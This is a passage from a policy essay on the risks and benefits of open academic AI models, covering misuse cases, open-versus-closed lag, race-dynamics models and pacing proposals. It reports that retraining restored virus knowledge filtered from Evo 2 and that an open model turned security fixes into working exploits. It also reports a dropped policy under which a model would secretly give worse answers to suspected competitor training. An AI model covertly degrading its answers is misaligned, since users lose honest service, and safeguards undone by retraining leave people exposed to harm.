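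OpenAI and Google kept the weights of their comparable image generators private, but anyone who wanted sexual images of real people, or of children, could download Stable Diffusion and run it where no company could stop them. In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found nearly 3,000 AI-generated images that broke UK law on child sexual abuse material, all posted to a single dark-web forum within one month.

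Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, a list of 5.85 billion links to captioned images that the German non-profit LAION compiled from the web. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries suspected of linking to child sexual abuse material, and outside organisations confirmed more than 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew the list and published a cleaned version in August 2024, with 2,236 links removed. It is unclear how much these images affected what the model could produce, because a model can also combine concepts it learned separately.

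Thiel could discover this because LAION had published its list. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google could have searched their image data the same way. But openness also made the problem harder to fix, since people had already copied the list and the models trained on it. Runway removed one popular version of Stable Diffusion from Hugging Face in 2024, and other users soon uploaded it again.

### Evo 2

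Evo 2 is a language model for DNA. The non-profit Arc Institute built it with Stanford, other universities and Nvidia, and released its weights, code and data in February 2025. The largest version has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion DNA letters. By the 6 × N × D rule, training took about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly as much as Marin's largest run. Frontier chatbots are trained with far more compute, but this was enough to make Evo 2 one of the largest biology models in the world.

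To reduce the risk of misuse, Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals, plants and fungi from its training data, then checked that the model predicted such sequences poorly. Later in 2025, outside researchers tested this safeguard. One team trained a smaller version of Evo 2 further and found that it regained some of the missing ability, though it did only slightly better than chance on one of the harder tests. Another team found traces of relevant information in the model even without retraining.

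These results are less encouraging than those of *Deep Ignorance*, in which text models trained on filtered data withstood a great deal of retraining. They suggest that leaving data out of training delays people who can get it elsewhere, but doesn't stop them. However, making a virus takes laboratory skill and equipment, not just a predicted sequence. Nobody is known to have used Evo 2 to cause harm.

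### A test for marginal risk

These cases differ in how much the release added to what people could already do. Kapoor and colleagues call this the marginal risk and propose six steps for estimating it. They apply the steps to intimate images altered without the subject's consent, and their answers fit Stable Diffusion well.

| Step | Question | Answer for altered intimate images |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with which resources? | Individuals and online groups make sexual images of public figures or people they know |
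| 2. Existing risk | How common is the harm without open models? | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping; one earlier bot produced over 100,000 images of women |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm? | Social media platforms remove images, and a non-profit coordinates removals between them |
| 4. Marginal risk | What do open models add? | Users can adapt them to a particular person, with less skill than Photoshop takes; there are several documented incidents |
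| 5. New defences | How easily can society respond? | Recalling the models is not feasible, but action against specially adapted versions and the images is |
| 6. Uncertainty | What does the answer assume? | Old models will stay in use, and some sharing will move to private channels |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk here is considerable. They concluded the opposite about automated searches for software flaws, where they knew of no attacker who had used an open model successfully and thought that defenders would benefit from the same tools. They also found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps needed to assess marginal risk. For example, a study might show that a model gives accurate information about dangerous germs but not check whether a web search gives the same information.

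WormGPT is much weaker evidence of marginal risk. Fraudulent emails were common before it, spam filters catch many of them whoever writes them, and other models could write them too.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the test doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. They also leave out the possibility that AI systems escape human control. Several of them, including Liang and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, have led open model projects, so they have a stake in the answer. However, the steps of the test don't favour either side, as the result for intimate images shows.

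Answers can also go out of date. The finding about software flaws was reasonable in early 2024, but *Open-weight models*, Epoch AI's list of its findings, includes an October 2026 test in which the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

### How far open-weight models lag

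For a general-purpose model, marginal risk depends mostly on what people can already download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how long ago a public closed model first matched each open one on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

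The lag of open-weight models was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it will grow each day until a better open-weight model appears. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the true frontier could be longer.

Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) bases its estimate on GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model in Epoch AI's tests. AISI found a lag of four to seven months for an earlier version, GLM-5.2, and six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so it isn't clear whether the gap has started to widen again.

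The measured lag between open and closed models depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, possibly because developers prepare their models for the tests they can see. A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability when closed models have just improved sharply, as two did in cybersecurity in April 2026. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release but was significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

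### What an academic release adds today

Fully open models are even further behind. Marin's Snowball, for example, trails the best open-weight models of its size by roughly a year, so a criminal who wants help with hacking has no reason to choose it over GLM-5.3.

A criminal also does not need an academic model to avoid safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 a set of tasks in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology, and the model refused none of them. Another general-purpose language model from a university would therefore add almost no misuse risk at present. If companies stopped releasing the weights of strong models, this would change only gradually, because existing copies would remain.

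The answer is different when a university releases the first or best model of its kind. Stable Diffusion took little computation to train compared with language models, but it was better than anything the public could already download. Evo 2 is in a similar position in biology. A rule based only on the size of the training run would treat Evo 2 and Marin's largest model alike, even though Evo 2 is among the best models in its field and Marin's is far behind the best in its own.

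Özcan and colleagues also warn that fully open projects, which publish their training data and code along with the weights, make it easier for people to retrain a model for other purposes, including harmful ones. They write that EleutherAI's GPT models typically lacked a formal process for deciding on release. They don't estimate this added risk. It is probably small for a model well behind the ones criminals can already download, and the same materials made *Deep Ignorance* possible.

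### Small risks that add up

The marginal risk of each open release can look small while the total risk becomes large, because each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one. Suppose each new open model raises the number of successful attacks by 2% over the level just before it. Every developer could truthfully call its own contribution minor, but 35 such releases would double the number of attacks, since 1.02^35 is about 2.

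This objection works well against a series of models that each become the best available, but less well against models that trail the leaders, because even 35 of those may add nothing. A trailing model can still add a little if it is easier to run on cheap hardware or works better in a language that the leading models handle badly.

Publishing a training method can add to the risk of misuse for longer than releasing the model itself. A model that is a year behind today will interest few people in two years, but developers may still be using its training method, and they can apply it to much more capable models. Alpaca, for example, is obsolete, but developers routinely use its method of training a small model on a larger model's answers. Comparing one set of weights with another misses this effect, so a university that publishes both the weights and the method needs to assess separately what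 the method adds.

### Caution and preparation

*Beyond the Binary* argues that developers should release weights only when they have credible evidence that the risks are manageable. Özcan and colleagues warn against waiting for proof of harm. They write that the lack of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety, because the models are improving quickly and nobody can undo a release.

Özcan and colleagues also argue that caution by one developer achieves little. In 2025 Anthropic restricted Claude Opus 4 partly because it might help people make weapons of mass destruction. By July, DeepSeek's openly released R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general tests of ability. Those tests don't measure how much a model can help with weapons, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but there was no common standard for checking. They accept that open access may remain appropriate for most systems,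 so their view is compatible with releasing Olmo or Marin.

Alexander is neutral on open weights and argues in Astral Codex Ten against spending political effort on a ban now. Alexander estimates that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about six months for several years. If the closed models are aligned but the open ones turn out to be dangerous, Alexander argues, the closed models will have those six months to warn people and prepare a response. AISI also describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare, but adds that it is short. Raschka measures the lag at only about half of Alexander's estimate, though six months is about right for cybersecurity.

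For misuse by criminals, Alexander relies more on public reaction than on the lag, arguing that AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and that governments will clamp down after the first serious incidents. However, a ban at that point would stop only new releases. The model used in the first attack and every other open model already released would still be on people's computers.

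Events in late 2026 have tested this argument without settling it. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) had written that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Claude Mythos, a model whose hacking ability had caused alarm in April. More than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, there was little public evidence of large new harm. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, known as "Black October", followed. Lambert mostly stands by the earlier view but is nervous about it. Defenders may have made many of the disclosures, and finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Nobody has yet shown how much open models contributed to Black October.

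Biology is the hardest case for Alexander. The main counterargument, which Alexander raises, is that bioterrorism is so rare and AI is advancing so fast that a very large attack might become possible before a small one has served as a warning. Alexander thinks it more likely that attempts would become more frequent as they became easier, or that hacking would alarm governments first. The lag between closed and open models also helps less in biology, at least for specialised models. When a university or non-profit openly releases the leading model in its field, as Arc did with Evo 2, no closed model is six months ahead of it to help people prepare.

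## Whether open academic work speeds up or slows down the AI race

Critics of open academic work fear that it makes AI companies less careful by shortening their leads over rivals. A company that is six months ahead can spend some of that time on safety tests and still come first, which it couldn't do with a lead of two weeks.

In this section, an AI race is a situation in which developers cut precautions because a rival might arrive first. Fast progress alone doesn't make a race, since a company without competitors might move quickly just because its products sell well. Two slow competitors would also be racing if they skipped tests for fear of each other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a narrower definition, under which an actor races if its main aim in frontier AI is to build a system as capable as the most competent humans before anyone else does. By that definition, they did not think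 in 2025 that a race had begun.

They also set out the reasoning that makes racing look sensible. Suppose two countries each get 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country then does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this reasoning because they think racing makes catastrophe so much more likely that even the probable winner would be worse off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would probably take time and money away from safety research and encourage secrecy, which would leave academics with even less to study.

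### The *Racing to the Precipice* model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how competition could lead AI teams to cut precautions. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

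A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much capability matters relative to cutting corners. When µ is low, cutting corners can easily decide who wins.

In an example with µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams both start with a safety of 0.8, and neither knows how capable either of them is. If one team cuts its safety to 0.79, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. Winning instead of losing is worth about 0.8, so the team gains 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. The cut also adds a percentage point of disaster risk in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The team comes out ahead, and the other team has the same incentive to cut. Both stop at a safety of 0.5,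 where the gain and the loss are equal, and the chance of disaster is then 50%. Each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept full safety.

The same reasoning for n teams gives

s = µ / (e × n)

whenever this is below 1. More teams make things worse because each one wins less often and so has less to lose from an unsafe AI. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80%.

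Knowing more about rivals can also raise the risk. Suppose every team knows every capability, and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team. If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing just under 0.2. That would give it almost a 20% chance of success, which is better than the zero it gets if the leader succeeds. To make overtaking pointless, the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3. In general, the leader's safety is its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. The average lead between two teams is a third when µ = 1, so the average risk is 67%.

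The table gives the risk of disaster at e = 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

These patterns have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and µ is high, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. When enmity is low, it can also be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own.

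The percentages follow from invented payoffs, so only the direction of each effect is informative. The model also leaves out safety research. A team that takes precautions loses part of its lead, and no outsider can publish a technique that reduces this loss for everyone. The model can therefore represent the harm that academic work might do through competition, but not the good it might do.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simple race game were drawn to unsafe development when it offered a chance to recover from a disadvantage, even at considerable risk to themselves. The analyses were exploratory, and a game is weak evidence about companies. But the finding complicates the case against helping followers, since a follower that is closer to the leader may be less inclined to take such risks.

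### How openness narrows a leader's margin

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) applied similar reasoning to publication. If everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them can get close to the frontier. The leader then can't pause to build and test a safety method, because a six-month delay would let somebody less careful take the lead. It also can't accept a handicap, such as a safe system that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

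Bostrom thought that sharing safety techniques was clearly good as long as it didn't give away too much else. He also thought that openness about science and code does less harm while dangerous AI is still far off, because the information would spread anyway before the final stage. Researchers could therefore publish early and stop later. But he wrote this in 2017, when the largest companies still published most of their research, and people who expect dangerous systems within a few years can't rely on the argument about timing now.

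Openness may also reduce enmity. Developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety. In the model with full information, halving enmity doubles the leader's safety, which is enough to offset a halving of its lead. Nobody knows whether publishing changes how companies or governments see each other by that much.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that competing companies would choose to slow to the pace they would set by coordinating if they all published their capability findings immediately. None could get ahead, and each would bear all the extra danger that its own research created. Without this openness, adding companies makes each one race harder in this model too. In Gan's example, three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to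 AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on research would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

A little openness can make a race tighter, while complete openness could remove the reason to race. Academic publication can't remove that reason, because Gan's result depends on the leading companies publishing their own findings. If only universities publish, followers get some help and the leaders can still pull ahead in secret.

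### How university work could affect the race

A university could add another team to the race, but in the model with full information, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team, so a team in a distant tenth place does not affect it. No company has reason to skip a safety test for fear that Marin, for example, will overtake it.

Published methods can tighten the race by helping the second-place company catch up. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and a university publishes a method worth two months of progress. If neither company had the method, both gain two months and the lead stays at six, although dangerous systems arrive sooner. If the leader already had it in secret, only the follower gains, and the lead shrinks to four months. The leader could then no longer spend six months on safety work without falling behind. This weakens a common defence of academic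 publication, which is that leading companies already know what universities publish. If they do, publishing won't speed up the frontier much, but it may still help other companies catch up.

It is unclear how much academic methods have narrowed real leads. Moonshot AI, for example, adopted the optimiser Muon, but estimates of Muon's value vary widely, and it came mostly from volunteers outside universities. Followers also have sources that no university can match. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Training on a frontier model's answers, called distillation, lets a follower copy some of that model's abilities directly.

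Academics also supply information about who is ahead. Princeton researchers, for example, created SWE-bench, a programming test that companies have often cited when launching models. In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, knowing exactly how close a rival is can make a team less careful. But companies can try each other's products on release day, so they probably learn little from academic tests that they couldn't find out alone. The same tests give governments and the public time to prepare, which Bostrom counts as a benefit of openness about capabilities.

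### What DeepSeek R1 did to its rivals

The best-documented reaction to an open release followed DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model that came out on 20 January 2025. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) says R1 matched or exceeded OpenAI's o1 in reasoning, at a reported training cost of under $6 million.

That $6 million price is misleading. It seems to be the cost of training DeepSeek-V3, the model that DeepSeek trained further to make R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.6 million at $2 an hour. That figure leaves out staff, earlier experiments and the further training for R1, which DeepSeek later said cost $294,000. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* also compares the $6 million with a 2024 forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that frontier training runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion by 2025 or 2026. But Amodei was forecasting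 the cost of new frontier models, and matching an existing one is usually much cheaper.

Investors and rivals reacted to R1 anyway. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out about $590 billion of its market value. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the new competition invigorating and wrote that the company would bring forward some releases. On 31 January OpenAI released o3-mini, its first reasoning model available to people without a subscription. It had already promised o3-mini for about that date, so R1 may have had more effect on who could use the model than on when it came out. Altman also conceded that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history on open source, and in August the company released its open-weight GPT-OSS models.

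These reactions show that OpenAI felt pressure to move faster, but they don't show that it gave up a precaution because of R1. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing of its newest models from months to days under competitive pressure. That cut is much closer to a race as defined here, but the rivals in the report were Meta, Google and xAI, not DeepSeek.

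DeepSeek, a company owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, developed R1 and released its weights and a paper, but not the training data or full training code. Academics made a smaller contribution. Students from Tsinghua and Peking universities working at the company co-wrote the 2024 paper that introduced GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning method, which simplified an earlier method from OpenAI. Other academics mostly became involved after R1's release. Within days, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced part of R1's results on a number puzzle, using a model with 3 billion parameters and less than $30 of computation.

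R1 is good evidence that an open model close to the frontier can make the leaders hurry. No release of Olmo, Apertus or Marin is known to have had a similar effect. Commercial incentives also help explain why the open models that worry leaders tend to come from companies just behind them. In the economic model of *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025), a firm may benefit from releasing a model only slightly better than the free alternatives, while a large lead gives it a reason to stay closed.

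### The argument that free models slow the frontier

Dean Ball drew the opposite conclusion about open models on 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, heads strategic futures at OpenAI, which sells access to closed models and would gain from weaker open competition. *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) quotes Ball as calling open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex", meaning spending on chips and data centres. Ball accepts that free models spread AI as quickly as closed ones, but argues that they slow the arrival of better models because nobody will pay billions for a training run if a free model soon matches the result.

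Suppose, using invented numbers, that a training run costs $10 billion and the company earns an extra $2 billion for each month before a free model catches up. The company would train the model if it had a six-month lead, which would earn it $12 billion, but not if it had a four-month lead, which would earn it only $8 billion.

A shorter lead makes the leader less careful in the *Racing to the Precipice* model, but makes the leader stop in Ball's argument. This is because Armstrong and colleagues assume that the prize is the same however narrowly a team wins, while Ball assumes that the prize is the money earned during the lead. If companies mainly want revenue from their next model, good free models may well slow them down. If they expect the first sufficiently powerful AI to bring lasting dominance, a lead of a few weeks might be enough to secure it, and free copies of earlier models won't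 discourage them.

Within a week, Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics published a reply to Ball, arguing that free substitutes pose little threat as long as customers will pay for frontier abilities, and that if customers switch, the frontier wasn't worth its price. Linux, a free operating system, copied many functions of Windows, yet it became the basis of Android and much of cloud computing, and companies made money from products built around it. Stout thinks Ball can't claim both that the frontier remains valuable and that open models will end investment in it.

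This works better as a defence of open competition than as a rebuttal of Ball's prediction. If customers do switch, investment in the frontier falls, as Ball expects, but Stout doesn't regard that as a problem. Two other critics, Neil Chilson and the developer Krish Ray, said that putting capable AI into more hands is also a form of acceleration. Ball agreed about the short term but maintained that investment would fall in the long term.

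Spending has not visibly followed Ball's prediction so far. Two weeks after R1 came out, Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced plans for about $75 billion of capital spending in 2025, up from about $53 billion the year before. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the quarter when Kimi K3 appeared. But companies sign contracts for this spending long in advance, and they might have spent even more without open competitors.

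University models are unlikely to slow progress this way because they are too weak to replace paid products. Bostrom discusses an economic model in which free innovation by philanthropists slows growth by crowding out commercial research. But he thinks open research probably speeds progress when it produces theory or better processes rather than a product that competes directly with commercial ones. Most academic scaling research produces theory or better processes. If Ball is right about company releases, Kimi K3 slows the frontier slightly, while a published training method still speeds it up.

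People who want frontier development to slow can propose what Ball complains about. Gold (2026), in *An open letter to Dario*, asks for a law requiring companies to release the weights of every model they offer to the public, and says this would slow frontier development. Gold doesn't explain how, but lost revenue is the obvious mechanism. The law would exempt internal models, so companies could keep their best systems private and use them for research. It would also give criminals the weights of every public frontier model.

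### Concentrated power and uncontrolled developers

Some supporters of open academic work accept that it adds competitors and see this as a benefit. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, argued in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026) that a handful of companies now decide who can work at the frontier and which research they may do. His example is an Anthropic policy that could secretly make a model's answers worse when a user seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic dropped the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its own to make.

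Konwinski wants universities, companies, governments and philanthropists to build "a heavyweight contender in the open", with frontier-scale computing. This project would let top researchers work at the frontier without joining a private company, and more of them could then look for mistakes in advanced systems, as happens in medicine and aviation. Konwinski accepts that the project would not match the largest companies' budgets, but hopes that limited resources would lead its researchers to safety methods those companies overlook.

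People who fear many uncontrolled developers answer that one reckless group may be enough to cause disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each developer able to build a dangerous system independently has a 5% chance of going ahead without adequate safeguards. The chance that at least one does so is 14% with three developers and 64% with twenty. Bostrom adds that some technologies may favour attack over defence. If engineering a destructive microbe becomes cheap while protection stays expensive, the danger rises with every independent group that has the means. Nor would many AI systems reliably keep each other in check, especially if their developers had all copied the same open design with the same flaw.

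Bostrom agrees with Konwinski that openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of AI. He prefers partial openness, which can let outsiders supervise a company's plans, goals and safety work without receiving all its code. This would meet one of Konwinski's aims by making companies more accountable, but it wouldn't let anyone else build at the frontier.

A single research commons would add only one contender to the race. In the *Racing to the Precipice* model with no information and µ = e = 1, going from five teams to six raises the risk of disaster from 80% to 83%. A public project with no product to sell might also be less hostile to its rivals. The larger danger is that others would copy what it published and become additional, unplanned contenders.

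Anthropic's experience suggests another drawback. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends the idea that a responsible company can pull others towards better safety practices, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's example encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to improve their practices. An open contender would face the same problem if it came close enough to the frontier to set an example.

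### What pacing would change

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to make deliberate pacing possible. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, describe pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a given level of capability. They offer four options for American companies:

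- a temporary pause in improving frontier models, including those that companies use only internally
- minimum shares of computing power for outside customers (perhaps 70%) and for safety research that companies must publish (perhaps 25%)
- a rule that companies may use only models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months, to automate AI research
- a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per month, which independent assessors would estimate

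The second option would change universities' role the most. A quarter of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025 was about 190 times what Marin had for its largest run. If companies had to publish the code and results of safety research at that scale, outsiders would have far more to check and build on, and academics would less often be the only public source of a finding.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing AI training without stopping it, starting with independent evaluators inside companies, then coordination within democracies, and then agreements with authoritarian governments. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked for this, and objects to letting company heads decide how the industry regulates itself. Independent academics could help judge whether a slowdown serves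 the public or just the leading company.

In November, Amodei added a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help improve future ones. Anthropic is voluntarily trying 14 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median estimates, with wide uncertainty, that the longer period would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months and that 14 days would delay it by about four weeks. By the earlier calculation, a published method that halved the computation needed for a given result would save about three months for a company with no substitute for it. So even one such method could undo much of a delay this short.

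If the leaders slow down while followers keep going, the followers catch up, and open research helps them do it faster. But followers also depend on the leaders. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse models and algorithms to steal.

One example, again with invented numbers, shows both effects. A leader is 30 points ahead of a follower, and both advance by 10 points a month. The follower gets 5 points from its own research, 4 from copying the leader and 1 from open academic work. Then the leader slows to 5 points a month, which halves what the follower can copy. The follower now advances by 5 + 2 + 1 = 8 points a month and catches up in 10 months. If the academic work stopped when the leader slowed down, the follower would advance by 7 points a month and need 15 months.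 Open research supplies only a tenth of the follower's progress before the slowdown, but it cuts the leader's time for safety work by a third.

In this example, a follower that only copied would never catch up, so the outcome depends on how much followers can do by themselves. It also depends on the leader's computing power. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American laboratory could do research about 1.9 times as fast as a Chinese counterpart at equal capability. If so, American companies could lose some of their lead and regain it later. Parrack also warns that the lead means little while rivals can distil or steal the leader's models, so better security might protect it more than limits on academic publishing would.

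Pacing would not soon turn universities into frontier developers. A project with a flat budget that gained threefold a year from better methods would need almost five years to make up a 200-fold gap in computation, which is only the gap between Marin and a model from 2025. Well-funded followers could narrow the gap much faster. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

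Stafford and Trager (2022) describe one form such an agreement could take, in which the follower gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when the prize is large, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Academic publication could affect such a deal by narrowing the gap and by giving away some of what the leader had to offer. Universities currently hold few discoveries that a leading company would want to trade, so the leader would still have plenty to bargain with.

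## Forms of participation and their different balances of benefit and harm

A university group choosing its next project needs to know who would use what it releases and whether someone else was about to release it anyway. An average verdict on academic research is of little use for this choice, because the four projects below differ so much on these points that a group could reasonably take on one and refuse another.

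### A suite of small models with every checkpoint public

Suppose a group trains ten models of up to 7 billion parameters on the same text and publishes the data and hundreds of checkpoints. Safety researchers could then see when a behaviour appears during training, change the data and retrain. The release would spread almost no capability, because anyone can already download far better models.

The need for another suite is less clear. Pythia filled an obvious gap in 2023, but Ai2 released Olmicro for much the same purpose in November 2026, so existing suites now provide most of what a new general-purpose suite would offer. The group could add more by including a comparison that those suites lack. For example, it could train a matching set of models on data without any text about AI, to test whether the effect Tice and colleagues found at one model size grows or shrinks with scale.

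The main risk is wasting money, unless the behaviour appears consistently only in much larger models, as emergent misalignment from insecure code did. In that case the verdict would change, because the suite could give false reassurance.

### A paper that makes training much cheaper

Now suppose the group finds a way to train an equally good model with a fifth of the computation. This helps safety research, since a $40,000 training run in *Alignment Pretraining* would cost $8,000, but it also helps every other developer. If computation grows fivefold each year, the method moves a developer with no substitute ahead by twelve months. If the developer had an 80% chance of finding an equivalent in time, the average gain is 2.4 months.

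When academics publish a training method, the balance of benefit and harm depends most on whether the leading companies already have it. If they do, the paper mainly helps those trying to catch up. Academics usually can't find out, because companies keep their training methods secret.

The paper would do more harm if governments banned training runs above a certain number of FLOP, a limit that doesn't exist today. A fivefold reduction in compute would then let developers legally train models that used to need five times the limit. Of the four projects, this one has the weakest safety case, unless the method helps safety experiments much more than ordinary training.

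### A near-frontier model developed in the open

No university can afford this project now, but Konwinski's open contender or Lambert's consortium might be able to. The project would give outside researchers a strong model together with its full training history, so they could look for advanced behaviour, such as sabotage or recognising a test, and trace it to a stage of training. At present they can look for such behaviour in company models, but they can trace behaviour to a stage of training only in much weaker open models.

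The project would also release weights that nobody could take back and a recipe that worked at large scale. Companies would probably have released similar weights anyway, since the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed one in early December 2026. They would not have published the logs, failed experiments or data mix, so the recipe may add more than the weights to what other developers can do, even though the weights would get more attention.

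If companies stopped releasing strong models, the open project's weights would become the main source of near-frontier capability for everyone, including criminals. The team could reduce that risk by treating separately the kinds of openness that Marin combines. It could publish its forecasts and the live loss during training, let selected safety researchers examine the checkpoints, and wait until it has tested the finished model to decide whether to release the weights and recipe.

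### A biology model without the hazardous data

A model like Evo 2 helps biologists, and leaving the genomes of dangerous viruses out of its training data tests a safeguard that other developers might copy. But such a model may be the best of its kind, so its developers can't assume that somebody else would have released the same capability.

The decision to release the weights depends on how easily an outsider could restore the excluded knowledge. The group can test this by trying to restore it before release. If a small team with public data can do so in a week, the exclusion delays outsiders by only a week. In that case, the group could withhold the weights and run the model for users on its own computers, which would be enough for biologists who only need its predictions. If a serious attempt fails, the case for release is much stronger, although a later team might succeed with better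 methods.

### Staged release

A developer can widen access to a model gradually instead of publishing the weights on the first day or never publishing them. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from the AI company Thinking Machines, proposes widening access only as far as the evidence supports. Possible stages include monitored use through an interface, further training on the developer's servers and access for vetted defenders. Defenders could then repair their systems and build tools before attackers had the weights.

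Thinking Machines released the weights of its model Inkling after checking whether they would add to the risk from existing open-weight models. It ran internal tests and trained the model further to bring out its worst-case abilities. It also considered whether Inkling might be easier to misuse than an equally capable rival, which comparing test scores alone would miss. It gave four outside organisations early access, but the company made the final judgement about its own product, concluding that a material increase in risk was unlikely.

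OpenAI had tried something similar in 2019, when it withheld the full version of GPT-2 over fears of misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It released progressively larger versions and finally the full model that November. By then, two Brown University graduates had trained and published a copy. Holding a model back only delays access until somebody else releases an equivalent.

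Hosting a model for outside users is also a practical problem for universities, because they need chips to run it and staff to watch for misuse, often after the training grant has run out. Hosting costs were one reason Stanford withdrew its Alpaca demonstration.

### Research access to company models

Academics can also study a company's model instead of releasing their own. Under structured access, the company keeps the weights but lets approved researchers do more than ordinary customers can, such as train a copy on the company's servers or read the model's internal activity. No new capability spreads, and the researchers work with a more advanced model than they could build.

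Researchers discovered emergent misalignment using OpenAI's commercial service for customising models, even though it gave them no checkpoints. Companies also decide who gets access and can end it at any time. A law could give researchers a right of access, but it would have to cover training records as well as finished models to replace what Pythia or Olmo offers.

### Evaluators inside companies

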